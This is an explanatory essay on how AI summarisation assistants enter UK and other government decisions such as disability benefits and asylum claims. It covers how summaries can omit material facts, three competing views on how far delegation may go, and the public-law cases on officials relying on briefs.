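# AI assistants in government decisions: provenance logs, official review, and the right to challenge

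## How an AI assistant enters an official decision

Public authorities decide who receives a disability benefit, who gets asylum, who may work with children and who wins an appeal. Legislation gives each decision to a particular person or body (the authority), such as a minister, an official, a tribunal or a judge. An AI assistant is software that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to extract facts, summarise evidence, suggest outcomes or draft letters for an official. The assistant has no legal power, but it can affect the outcome because officials decide based on what they read, and assistants now write some of it.

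Several governments already work this way:

- The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which keeps the lists of people barred from working with children, attaches an AI summary to referrals in a caseload of about 1,200 a month, according to Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*.
- The UK interior ministry has piloted summaries of asylum interviews, which it describes in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).
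- The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses an AI tool to match the illness a benefit claimant enters to the closest condition on a central list, as the Big Issue reported.
- The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI in claims processing, where some staff report incorrect information, according to Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*.

### The stages of a decision

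Personal independence payment (PIP), a UK benefit for people whose physical or mental condition limits their daily living or mobility, shows the usual order of steps in an administrative decision. The ongoing Timms Review of PIP counts 4 million people entitled to it as of April 2026.

The decision starts with a legal power that belongs to the Secretary of State for Work and Pensions under *The Social Security (Personal Independence Payment) Regulations 2013* (2013). In practice, a DWP official exercises this power in the minister's name. The official then gathers evidence. The department can require the claimant to provide any information it needs, normally within one month, and to speak to an approved assessor in person, by telephone or by video. If the claimant fails to meet either requirement without good reason, the department refuses the claim.

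The official uses the claim form, the assessor's report and the medical letters (together, the source record) to establish the facts: how far the claimant can walk, how often, and with what effects. The official then applies the legal test, which for PIP is based on points. Each activity has a list of descriptors, which are scored statements of what a person can do. Eight points for mobility lead to the standard rate and twelve to the enhanced rate. A claimant satisfies a descriptor only if she can do the activity safely, to an acceptable standard, repeatedly and within a reasonable time, and the descriptor must usually apply on more than half of the days. The handbook of Northern Ireland's Department for Communities sums up the four conditions as "reliably". The Regulations define three of them, but the charity CPAG points out that "to an acceptable standard" has no legal definition, so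 somebody has to judge what it means for each claimant.

The official gives reasons, and a claimant who disagrees can ask for a reconsideration, which is a fresh decision on the same case by an official. The claimant can then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, and after that to the Upper Tribunal if the First-tier Tribunal made an error of law. *RH v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2025) went through all of these stages. A man with chronic fatigue syndrome said that on a bad day he needed to rest for 30 minutes before 20 minutes of activity and for another 30 minutes afterwards. The DWP turned him down in January 2023 and confirmed this on reconsideration in March, and the First-tier Tribunal dismissed his appeal. More than two years after the original decision, the Upper Tribunal sent the case back for a new hearing because the First-tier Tribunal had accepted that he needed rest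 after an activity but had not adequately explained why he could still do things "repeatedly".

Some choices along this route, called material judgements, can change the outcome. The authority makes them when it finds facts, weighs them, applies the legal test, or uses any discretion, for instance by allowing a claimant more than a month to send evidence. Deciding that a claimant's pain makes no difference to her score is a material judgement, but putting the file in date order is not.

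### The walking case

The rules in this example are real, but the claimant, her file and its summary are invented. The claimant has applied for PIP and has a 60-page file. One page records that she can walk 50 metres "but with pain on most days". An assistant summarises the file for the official and shortens this to "can walk 50 metres". In this example, she walks without a stick and scores nothing on the other mobility activity.

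The official can score the claim directly from that summary. Moving more than 20 but no more than 50 metres unaided scores 8 points, so the claimant gets the standard rate.

The six missing words affect two parts of the test. Pain affects whether she walks to an acceptable standard, and "on most days" affects frequency. Citizens Advice's *How the DWP makes a decision on PIP claims* explains "most days" as more than 50% of days. An official who reads the full sentence has to ask whether walking 50 metres in pain counts and, if it does not, how far she can go before the pain makes her walking unacceptable. If the answer is 20 metres or less, she scores 12 points and gets the enhanced rate. The official might instead conclude that the pain is slight and that 8 points is right. With the short version, she gets 8 points without anyone making the judgement about pain that the law requires.

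People make the same mistake without any software. In the Upper Tribunal case *PS v SSWP* (2016), a lower tribunal had accepted that a man with a spinal condition was in constant pain, found that he could walk slowly for about two minutes, and given him 4 points. The DWP defended the result by asking why he would keep walking through significant pain if he did not have to. The judge pointed to the man's request for reconsideration, which explained that he would rather push through the pain and stay active. The judge held that the tribunal had made an error of law by not considering how pain affected the standard of his walking. Under the DWP's current guidance for assessors, the *PIP assessment guide part 2*, the fact that someone can complete an activity is also not enough evidence of ability.

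That tribunal had the evidence of pain and still missed the question it raised, so access to the full record does not guarantee that an official will notice the question. But the man could point to the record on appeal, and the judge could quote it. An official who has only "can walk 50 metres" has nothing to prompt the question.

### From finding a passage to deciding

An assistant can do seven kinds of work on a file like this one. The table lists them roughly in order of how much of the authority's job they cover, from the smallest share to the whole job.

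| Task | What the assistant does | Material judgement it may absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Find a passage | Points the official to places in the source record | Which evidence the official reads, and which she never opens |
| Extract | Copies stated facts into set fields, without rewording | Which of several conflicting statements fills the field |
| Summarise | Writes new text that condenses the source record | Which facts count, and how much weight they seem to deserve |
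| Classify | Proposes a category for a case or a fact | Whether the facts fit a legal or administrative category |
| Suggest an outcome | Proposes a finding, a score or a result | How the legal test applies to the facts |
| Draft reasons | Writes the explanation for the decision | The reasoning, if the official had not already worked it out |
| Decide | Issues the result with no official choosing it | All of them |

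The order is only approximate, because extraction is mechanical for some fields but requires judgement for others. *Gavel* (2026), a benchmark for work on long legal files, tested a small open-weight model on 40 cases and scored it 0.96 out of 1 for filing dates and 0.34 for the factual basis of the case. Real files also contradict themselves. The man in *PS v SSWP* put his limit at under 20 metres in his claim form, wrote elsewhere that he could not walk fifty yards, and had walked 33 metres to the hearing room without stopping. An assistant with one box for "walking distance" can fill it with an exact copy of any of these. In the walking case, the same box would hold "50 metres" and omit the pain, because whoever designed the form had judged that distance was enough to record.

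A summary can also add a legal judgment that its source does not make. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests built on Korean court work, includes a statement about a Supreme Court ruling that a mortgage contract was void because one party lacked the capacity to make decisions. The statement also presented "void" as a better legal characterisation than "voidable", a preference the court had never adopted. GPT-4o accepted the statement, although experts marked it as overreach. According to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, guidance for judges in England and Wales suggests that AI tools may help to summarise large bodies of text, but warns against using them for legal research or analysis.

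Drafting reasons is near the bottom of the table, although it looks like clerical work. It may be only clerical if the official has already reasoned the case through. But if she has only a result in mind, the draft supplies reasoning that nobody went through. In *RH*, the appellant could attack the thin explanation, whereas a fluent draft could have hidden the gap in reasoning.

Some official decisions are already fully automated. A DWP minister confirmed, in an answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department automates some decisions and tells customers when it may have done so.

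### How a model writes a summary, and how it errs

Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then train it further on examples and human ratings so that the likely continuation is also a useful answer. To summarise a file, the software gives the model the file's text and an instruction. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the summary is complete. The model may reproduce a phrase from the file exactly if that is the likely continuation. But generating a sentence does not include comparing it with the source page, so developers have to add such checks separately.

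An AI assistant summarises a file by generating plausible text, so it can invent, omit or reword details. Where the file leaves a point open, the model can still produce a plausible continuation, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A summary has to omit some details, and what stays in depends on the instruction and on patterns from other texts. Unless the instruction covers the PIP test, the model may leave out "with pain on most days". Some material never reaches the model because the file is too long or a search step selected other passages. The model also composes new sentences, and the shorter, smoother wording often leaves out a qualification.

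Omission appears to be the most common of these errors. The best measurements come from medicine, where hospitals already use such tools on long records. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten doctors on 147 summaries and counted 46 reports of missing information against 5 of invented or wrong information. One of the five concerned a heart condition recorded as "severe" in the notes but "moderate" in the summary. The tool ran on a model from March 2023 that could take in only a few notes at a time, which will have worsened its results, but newer models still omit information. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays, and two clinicians reviewed the most likely omissions. They confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful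 omissions per summary, counting any that at least one of them accepted.

An omission is also hard to catch, because there is no sentence to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI checkers on pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one with a planted error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the checkers scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94% of pairs. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in 50 to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

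The evidence on rewording is less direct. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human-written ones. Readers found the human versions more informative and more faithful, and the models used fewer modifiers per noun phrase. The study did not count lost legal qualifications, but a summary with fewer modifiers can easily omit words like "severe" or "occasional" that carry them. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that when a document asserted a claim that conflicted with what a model had learned, the share of faithful summaries fell by 4 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model, and some models reversed the claim without notice. The study used documents written to provoke such errors. An ordinary remark about pain probably would not cause them,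 but a claimant's account of symptoms that contradict medical knowledge might.

In some settings, summaries written by people are often inaccurate too. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In one, a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI versions and 12 in the clinicians', and preferred the AI version in 25 of 70 cases. So an assistant may well summarise as accurately as a busy official. But an official who writes her own summary has at least seen the sentence about pain and may remember it when she reaches the legal test, while one who starts from the assistant's summary may never see it.

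Errors can also affect later decisions. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) describes how an omission or addition in police evidence could make a case look stronger or weaker than it is, and then influence a defence lawyer's advice on whether to plead guilty. By that stage several people have relied on the text, and each may assume that someone earlier checked it.

### Log, review and challenge

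Governments have three main safeguards against this, and they work at different times. A provenance log is the stored record of what went into an output, which version of the system produced it, and what officials then did with it, kept so that people can later reconstruct what happened. In the walking case, a log could show that the model received the page about pain, that the six words were missing from the output, and whether the official opened the page before she decided.

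In official review, the official checks the assistant's output against the source record before the decision and makes the material judgements herself. This keeps the decision with the authority and catches errors before they cost anyone money. A source link, which connects a statement in the output to the passage it rests on, makes checking quicker. If the summary said "can walk 50 metres", the link would take her to the original sentence, which continues "but with pain". Source links would not help with a fact that the summary leaves out entirely, because no statement would link to it.

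The person affected by a decision can challenge it by asking for reconsideration or appealing. They often know things that no official could learn from the file. The claimant in the walking case would notice at once that the summary left out her pain, if anyone showed it to her. But the right to challenge mostly protects people from decisions that wrongly go against them. Someone the DBS is minded to bar receives the information against them and has eight weeks to respond. Illingworth worries more about the opposite error, in which the summary misses a page of a referral and the case stops at the first look. The person referred then has no reason to complain, and the children put at risk will not know there was a decision to challenge.

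## Three views of how far an assistant may go

In April 2026 the Home Office began operating Asylum Case Summarisation, the interview-summary tool it had piloted. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers officials' questions about conditions in the country an asylum seeker fled. The Home Office regards both as aids. Three barristers instructed by the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights group, examined the tools and think both probably form part of the decision itself. Some scholars of American administrative law would instead ask whether outsiders can inspect the record of a decision and get its mistakes corrected, whichever steps a human performed.

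The Home Office takes what could fairly be called an "assistance view", the barristers a "filter view" and the scholars a "scrutiny view". All three apply well beyond asylum.

### The assistance view: an official reads the evidence and decides

In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) said that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim because it is only "an aid to case working". He added that they must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide, and that the department's quality checks include whether they considered every document submitted in support of the claim.

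Part of this argument is that the tool has no legal power. An official grants or refuses the claim and is responsible for the result, and a refused claimant can usually appeal to a judge with the interview transcript and recording. In Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), the barristers quote a stronger version of the argument from the department's evaluation of its pilots: the tools "do not, and cannot replace any part of the decision-making process".

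The rest of the argument is that a poor summary does limited damage if the official reads the whole transcript anyway. In the walking case, she would reach the page that mentions pain and see that the summary had left it out. The Home Office uses the same reasoning to explain why it does not tell asylum seekers about the tool. In reply to a freedom of information request, it described the summary as an additional aid that does not remove the official's duty to review the full transcript.

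Defenders of assistance can also point out that decision-makers have long relied on material prepared by others. A minister who signs a decision has usually read a submission from civil servants rather than the file behind it, and senior judges read notes prepared by their assistants. An asylum official may decide a claim without having interviewed the claimant, and may know the interview only from a typed transcript. Defenders argue that if the law allows this human preparation, it should also allow software that prepares material. The barristers accept this for some settings. They think a summary would be "invaluable" to a judge managing a lawsuit with a large volume of correspondence, most of it marginal.

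At least one American court has reasoned along these lines. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) cites *State v. Loomis*, in which a state supreme court allowed a criminal judge to consult an algorithm's score when sentencing, because the judge still made the choice and the score was not the "determinative factor" in the sentence.

Working without an assistant also has drawbacks. At the end of September 2025, 62,171 asylum cases covering 80,841 people were waiting for a first decision, even after the number of waiting cases had fallen by 36% in a year. A person with a good claim spends that wait without knowing whether she can stay. Interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and an official who reads them day after day will miss things. The barristers also concede that long transcripts are hard work, and they expect that a lighter load would help officials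 identify all the relevant facts. An assistant could therefore improve the quality of decisions as well as their speed, provided that it does not mislead the officials it helps.

Guidance for the whole of the UK government makes the same distinction between helping and deciding. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, which the Government Digital Service first published in February 2025, tells departments to keep "meaningful human control at the right stage". The barristers read this as permitting some automation but not an official who merely rubber-stamps the result. The Home Office has similarly defended a quite different technology, software it plans to use to estimate asylum seekers' ages from facial images. JURIST's *Rights group warns against UK facial age estimation plans for asylum process* (2026) reports the department's assurance that the software does not replace the human decision,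 because immigration officers remain responsible for weighing several factors, including demeanour.

The assistance view rules out some uses of AI because it depends on an accountable official doing the reading and the weighing. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes one such use, in which US federal agencies have sought to undo swaths of regulations using language models with barely any human oversight. The view's dependence on officials is also a weakness. A rule that officials must read everything protects claimants only if officials follow it, and a tool meant to save time gives them a reason not to.

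### The filter view: a summary is already part of the decision

The three barristers, Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, accept half of the Home Office's bolder claim, that as a matter of law the tools "cannot" replace any part of the decision. They seriously doubt the other half, that the tools "do not" replace any part of it, because both tools write new text for the official to consider instead of organising existing text.

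Their example of the alternative is an index. It might list paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 of the transcript as mentioning that the claimant was tortured because of his sexuality, and the official would then have to read his own words there. A summary replaces his words, and writing one involves choosing which facts to keep. That choice is part of the official's job, because she has a legal duty to consider every material fact. In the walking case, summarising the evidence as "can walk 50 metres" excludes the pain as irrelevant before the official has started work. An index can also leave out a relevant passage, such as paragraph 41, but it cannot reword the passages it lists.

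Rewording matters more for some kinds of evidence than others. Johari, a law lecturer who writes on refugee protection, distinguishes a tool that retrieves a claimant's account from one that reconstructs it. Claimants often describe persecution in fragments because of trauma, and their testimony reaches the official through an interpreter. A language model produces coherent prose even when its source is not coherent, so an official judging whether to believe a claimant may see a tidy story where the transcript has gaps, or lose the hesitant detail that made the account convincing.

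The barristers also find the promise to save time contradictory if the official has to read the whole transcript to confirm that the summary is right. They therefore suspect that officials will rely materially on the summaries, especially given automation bias. This argument is strong but not conclusive, because a reader who starts with an outline may get through 50 pages faster and may find a passage again more quickly when she writes her reasons. Finding passages more quickly requires source links, however, and the pilot version of the summary tool had none.

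In the Open Rights Group's June 2026 briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Sara Alsherif of the group and Sanjana Deen of SOAS University of London argue that both tools shape the information an official sees before she decides, and that requiring her to approve the final decision does not change that. They add that officials have no duty to verify the output against the source material. That can be true even if Norris is right that officials must read all the evidence, because reading a transcript is a different task from comparing a summary with it line by line. An official who has read the summary first may also go through the transcript looking for what she already expects.

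Ministers and judges have always worked from briefs, and Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, treats that history as a warning. China's emperors had the final say, but they could not read every report, and the people who controlled access and drafting gained lasting power over what was decided. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs began as messengers who carried urgent military orders past a slow bureaucracy. They later gained the authority to put some reports first and delay others, and so determined which problems the emperor treated as urgent, often without falsifying anything. Niu expects a similar drift wherever software retrieves, ranks and drafts, because approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the record behind it. The argument depends only on this difference in effort, so it does not matter that a summary tool lacks the eunuchs' ambitions. In Niu's view,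 rulers always had intermediaries, but whether anyone could check and contest the intermediaries' work varied.

This helps to explain why the barristers would let a judge use a summary of correspondence but object to the use of a summary in an asylum claim. At a hearing, the parties can direct the judge to a letter that the summary missed, but an asylum seeker does not know that the summary exists. Johari concludes that the asylum seeker's right of appeal against errors in the summary is then "formally present but substantively void". People who hold this view worry most about new text when it has no links to its source and nobody outside the department can see it.

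They disagree about the remedy. The barristers want safeguards:

- clear guidance that officials may not rely on the output alone
- technical measures that make officials view the source record, and show them where each summarised point comes from
- an audit trail of each step in the decision
- disclosure of the summary to the claimant before the decision, so that she or her adviser can correct it
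- tests of whether the summaries keep the material facts, in place of the Home Office's comparison of outcomes with and without the tools

They also think the department should first ask whether it needs generated text at all. It could index the transcripts, rewrite its country notes more clearly, hire more officials, or limit AI to claims that will clearly succeed.

*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the Open Rights Group, proposes such safeguards across government. Departments would assess a system's effect on human rights before using it, obtain authorisation for each specific use, and report incidents. Approval for high-risk systems would expire, and an independent regulator would oversee all of this. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes these safeguards so that individuals are not responsible for discovering that a system is unlawful.

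Others want AI kept out of asylum decisions altogether. In Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, Alsherif calls for an "immediate ban" on both tools, although the barristers quoted alongside her say that technology can assist decisions. On its campaign page, *Ban AI tools in asylum decision making*, the group asks supporters to write to their MPs. It argues that the stakes are life-changing, that applicants cannot check a summary they have never heard of, that a court case would take too long, and that governments tend to test new technology on vulnerable people before using it on everyone else. A more accurate model would not resolve that last objection, nor would it fully resolve Johari's. Johari regards the errors as a structural limit of applying a general model to testimony from cultures that its training data barely represents, but asks for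 disclosure and representative data rather than a ban.

The ban may not be absolute, since Alsherif's own briefing calls on the government to suspend the tools, publish its impact assessments, and consult civil society before any future deployment. In Human Rights Watch's open letter *UK Home Office should halt AI experiment on children seeking asylum* (2026), more than 60 groups make a similar demand about age estimation, asking the Home Office to release the information people would need to judge whether the technology is lawful and ethical.

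### The scrutiny view: outsiders can inspect the record and get errors fixed

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, starts from a problem that predates AI. Modern governments need experts, but courts, legislators and the public struggle to follow expert decisions. Since the 1880s, American law has responded by demanding records, reasons and procedures, which have accumulated until they too are hard to follow. Changing one number in a US air-quality standard recently took three years and involved 700,000 public comments and a 200-page introduction.

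Caputo's remedy is to make government "scrutable", meaning that people who took no part in a decision can understand it. They should be able to see the evidence, assumptions and reasons behind it and identify who is responsible. Human decisions do not automatically meet this standard. An official who refuses a disability claim writes down her reasons, but nobody can verify that those reasons produced the refusal, and she may not know herself. Caputo therefore gives less weight to which steps a human performed than to what an outsider can check afterwards.

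He proposes three legal changes. Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they rely on in making rules or deciding cases. It would describe the system's role, its data, its measured error rates for different groups of people, its stress tests and its version history, and it would name the officials responsible. It would also record whether human reviewers check the outputs and ever use their discretion to depart from them. Agencies would also have to give notice when they updated a system in a way that materially changed its results, such as the share of claims it approves, and explain the expected effect. Finally, courts would practise "deference to audit". A judge would ask whether the agency had tested the system properly and had its compliance independently verified. If so, the judge would presume the technical side of the decision was reasonable, but a claimant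 could still win by identifying a specific flaw the audit had missed.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor who directs the University of Pennsylvania's programme on regulation, compares AI systems with human officials in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He agrees with Aziz Huq, another law professor, that people have no right to a human decision as such. They should instead have a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Huq doubts that human contact always protects dignity, because a claimant may find it more humiliating to have a powerful stranger rank her in a few minutes than to receive an impersonal result. Coglianese adds that some people wait years for a human decision. He would put the effort into designing systems carefully, validating them, and auditing them repeatedly.

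Coglianese and Lai argue that human officials set a lower standard for AI to meet than people tend to assume. Officials get tired, favour evidence that confirms what they already believe, and show racial bias. Decisions on US disability benefits differ markedly from one official to the next. A department may also find it easier to fix a fault in a shared system than to retrain many people. Caputo likewise argues that a court-ordered correction to an algorithm reaches every case the system handles, while correcting one biased official on appeal does little for anyone else's case.

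Suppose the assistant in the walking case drops remarks about pain from thousands of files. An audit finds the pattern, the department changes the instruction once, and every later claimant benefits. But until someone finds the flaw, it affects every claimant, whereas a careless official would affect only her own cases. Correcting the system does not by itself help claimants whose decisions the flaw has already influenced. Caputo accepts that cancelling every decision made with a flawed system could overwhelm an agency and leave claimants unsure where they stand, so he would often have courts send the matter back to the agency while the existing decisions remain in force.

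The scrutiny view could permit more delegation than the other two, since it sets no fixed limit. Under the assistance view, delegation stops where the official no longer reads the evidence and decides. Under the filter view, it stops earlier, where text comes between the official and the evidence without adequate safeguards. Caputo's tests apply to the record, so a decision that no human made could in principle pass them. He begins with AI as an aid to human officials, but he also considers concentrating whole categories of decisions in one or a few systems. He would let AI systems audit other AI systems, because they could examine every case and the alternative is often "not human review but no review". Coglianese and Lai conclude that American law presents no intrinsic barrier to automation, even when it replaces human judgement.

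Caputo thinks AI suits high-volume decisions that leave officials little discretion, such as those on benefits and permits. He would not let it settle contested questions of value, such as how to balance privacy against security, because software can make a political choice look like a technical result. Government Executive (2025) reports that Coglianese thinks the US government makes too little use of AI, but warns that language models are generally poor at judging cause and effect. In *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, he worries that even responsible automation could leave people without human empathy.

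How much delegation this allows depends on which decisions really involve little discretion. Caputo puts disability benefits in that category, but in the walking case somebody has to judge whether walking in pain is acceptable. Asylum decisions are also high-volume, and British judges have called them "particularly fact sensitive". If many cases that look routine require this kind of judgement, there is less room for automation.

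The proposal also depends on good, affordable audits. Auditors would have to notice what a summary leaves out, and the AI checkers that Fox and colleagues tested were poor at that. Caputo says that if the cost of auditing grows as fast as the systems' complexity, his dossier will become one more layer of paperwork and the proposal will have failed.

### Five questions that divide the views

1. Where does the law draw the line? The assistance view needs the law to treat software that prepares material like staff who do so, as long as an official considers the evidence and makes the choice. The filter view needs courts to look behind the official's signature and treat the selection of facts as part of the decision. Supporters of a ban need a further rule, from Parliament or the courts, that no safeguard is enough in asylum cases. The scrutiny view needs the law to accept decisions with little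 human involvement if the system has passed a proper audit, and Coglianese and Lai's reading of American law does not settle that for Britain.

2. Are summaries neutral? For the assistance view to hold, they must be either neutral enough to leave the official's judgement intact or easy for her to correct from the source record. The filter view requires that a summary can steer the outcome even when every sentence in it is true. A permanent ban makes sense only if better models and better design cannot cure this. Holders of the scrutiny view can accept that summaries are slanted, provided that auditors can measure the slant and developers can remove it.

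3. What can logs prove? Without good evidence that the official considered the source record, the Home Office's assurance that a human decides rests on trust. The barristers need logs that reveal when an official has skipped the evidence, while a supporter of a ban would expect them to record clicks and miss the thinking. Caputo needs the most from them, because outsiders must be able to work out how an output arose and who was responsible for it.

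4. Do reviewers correct errors? The assistance view needs a yes, and it has to hold for busy officials with a long queue of cases. The barristers' position is that officials will often miss errors unless the system makes them look, and that safeguards can change this. Those who want a ban must doubt that safeguards would change it enough. The scrutiny view can survive a no if audits catch what individual reviewers miss.

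5. Does challenge work? If it does, existing rights to reconsideration and appeal can catch mistakes that get past the official, which is what the assistance view needs. The filter view implies that these rights fail unless claimants know about the summary and can see it. For the scrutiny view, one person's successful challenge must lead to a correction for everyone the same error affects, including people whose cases have already closed.

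## What public law requires of officials who rely on summaries and advice

Ministers and officials have long relied on summaries written by other people, and people who lost out have challenged the practice in court for almost a century. Courts have had few chances to rule on AI assistants, so these older rulings are the best guide to when such reliance is lawful.

Most of the British cases are judicial reviews, in which a judge decides whether an authority used its power lawfully but does not retake the decision. An authority acts unlawfully if, for example, it lets somebody else decide, ignores something it had to consider, or makes a decision that no reasonable authority could make. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture to government lawyers by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, applies these principles to software. Some of the leading cases are Australian or American and do not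 bind English courts, but English judges have borrowed from the Australian ones.

### Who may act for a minister

During the Second World War, a British civil servant ordered the requisition of a factory owned by a company called Carltona. The regulations gave this power to a minister, and the company argued that the minister had to consider the matter personally. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal disagreed because a minister's "functions are so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them" (quoted in FTB Chambers' barristers' slides, *Government Powers*, 2020). The official's decision counts in law as the minister's own, and the minister remains responsible for it. This is why a DWP official can decide a PIP claim that the Regulations assign to the Secretary of State.

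Sales warns against assuming that the Carltona rule extends to automated systems. The case concerned an authorised officer in the minister's department, and legislators have seldom had software in mind when giving a power to a named person. Parliament can authorise automated decisions by statute, as it did for social security in 1998 with an Act that lets a computer make certain decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Sales thinks legal power may not be a significant question where software only helps an official who actively decides.

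An official can hand over a decision without meaning to. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on good farmland. The housing minister refused permission under a policy of releasing such land only if the agriculture minister did not object. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had, in effect, made the decision. The housing minister could have followed his colleague's advice every time, provided he also considered each case himself.

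An assistant that proposes a score could end up in the agriculture minister's position if officials always adopt its proposal, and the temptation to do so is considerable. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who has found rubber-stamping justified in some settings, including where it helps overworked officials reach decent decisions with a tolerable amount of time and effort. A language model can supply both the recommendation and reasons for it. The post then asks whether thinking is a duty that an official cannot delegate.

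English law already comes close to that position for anyone who exercises a discretion. Sales suggests that an official could lawfully use software if she can show that her oversight was more than token, that she had the authority and competence to change the result, and that she considered all the relevant data. He doubts that AI is currently suited to judgements such as whether someone is "of good character". Deciding whether walking in pain is "acceptable" seems a similar judgement.

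The three barristers instructed by the Open Rights Group found no unlawful delegation in the Home Office's use of asylum tools. On the facts they had in February 2026, officials appeared to be using the tools as an aid and still exercising their own judgement. The barristers added that this conclusion could change depending on how officials use the tools in practice. Their more serious objections concern what officials know when they make a decision.

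### Whether a computer-generated letter is a decision

Mr Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, lost a case because no official had thought through the decision that a letter in his favour appeared to convey. He owed the tax office a large sum, part of it interest. In 2014 an officer typed some details into a template system, which produced a letter offering to settle his account for a lump sum of about A$839,000, described as including interest. He borrowed money and paid. The tax office then told him that it had never decided to waive the rest of the interest and that it had sent the letter in error.

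In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The tax office's letter expressed a conclusion that the officer had not reached. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with automation, and that people should be able to rely on what an authority sends them in its own name.

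In this case, the majority's test protected the authority from its own mistake and left the citizen to bear the consequences, even though it may look like a protection for human judgement because it denies legal force to text that nobody thought through. If English courts applied the same test, a department might be able to disown a favourable letter that its assistant had drafted and an official had sent unread, and a claimant who received an unfavourable one would be unsure whether there was yet a decision to appeal against. The ruling does not bind English courts, and Kerr's dissent seems the better guide for a government that sends out drafted letters in bulk.

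### Briefs that leave out a material fact

Australia's High Court considered omissions from a minister's brief in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986). A commissioner had recommended granting land in the Northern Territory to its traditional Aboriginal owners, and had reported on the harm this might do to others. The report understated the harm to Peko-Wallsend, a mining company with a uranium deposit in the area, partly because the company had not disclosed the deposit's exact location. The company later wrote to the government to correct this, but officials left the correction out of their brief to a new minister, who approved the grant.

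The court held that the minister's decision was invalid even though his department had the letters. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister may rely on a departmental summary. But if the summary omits a material fact that the minister is bound to consider, and the fact is not trivial, the minister has failed to consider it. This rule applies only to facts that the legislation, expressly or by implication, obliges the decision-maker to consider, so omitting a fact that is merely useful does not invalidate a decision.

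The English Court of Appeal drew on that ruling in *National Association of Health Stores v Department of Health* (2005). Ministers had banned kava-kava, a herbal remedy for anxiety, from sale as a medicine and from use in food. Health shops complained that the ministers did not know that a leading expert, Professor Ernst, opposed the ban and had published a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) supporting his view. The department answered that its civil servants knew, and that the law should treat their knowledge as the ministers' own.

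A lower court had accepted this answer, but the Court of Appeal rejected it. According to the legal database Casemine's summary of the ruling, Carltona allows civil servants to act in a minister's name but does not treat the minister as knowing everything they know. The health shops still lost. A minister must know enough to take everything legally relevant into account, but need not know every detail. The minister who signed the medicines ban knew enough, having been told that Ernst dissented and given a summary of his objections.

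This reasoning applies at least as strongly to software. If a civil servant's knowledge does not automatically become the minister's, an official has not considered page 37 of a file just because a model processed it. The Open Rights Group's barristers take the same view of asylum decisions, arguing that the official must properly consider each relevant point herself, even if the tool has already processed it.

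In *Save Stonehenge World Heritage Site Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2021), England's High Court quashed a minister's approval of a road partly because he had relied on an inadequate summary. The government's road company wanted to build a dual carriageway through the Stonehenge World Heritage Site, partly in a tunnel. Five inspectors examined the plan and recommended refusal, but the Transport Secretary approved it in November 2020. Everyone agreed that he had to consider how the road would affect each protected heritage asset. The judge accepted that a "sufficient precis" could meet this requirement, but found the one the minister relied on legally insufficient. He also quashed the approval because the minister had not properly compared alternatives to part of the route.

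In *R (Save Stonehenge WHS Ltd) v Transport Secretary* (2022), where the inspectors agreed with the road company about the effect on an asset, they did not summarise that effect in their report. The minister's briefing did not cover those assets either, so, as Estates Gazette reports the ruling, he could not form any conclusion about them, "whether in agreement or disagreement". According to the law report, he did not have the underlying environmental statement or heritage assessment before him, although he said in his decision letter that he had taken the environmental information into account. Human summarisers tend to leave out what nobody disputes, and an AI assistant told to be brief may well do the same.

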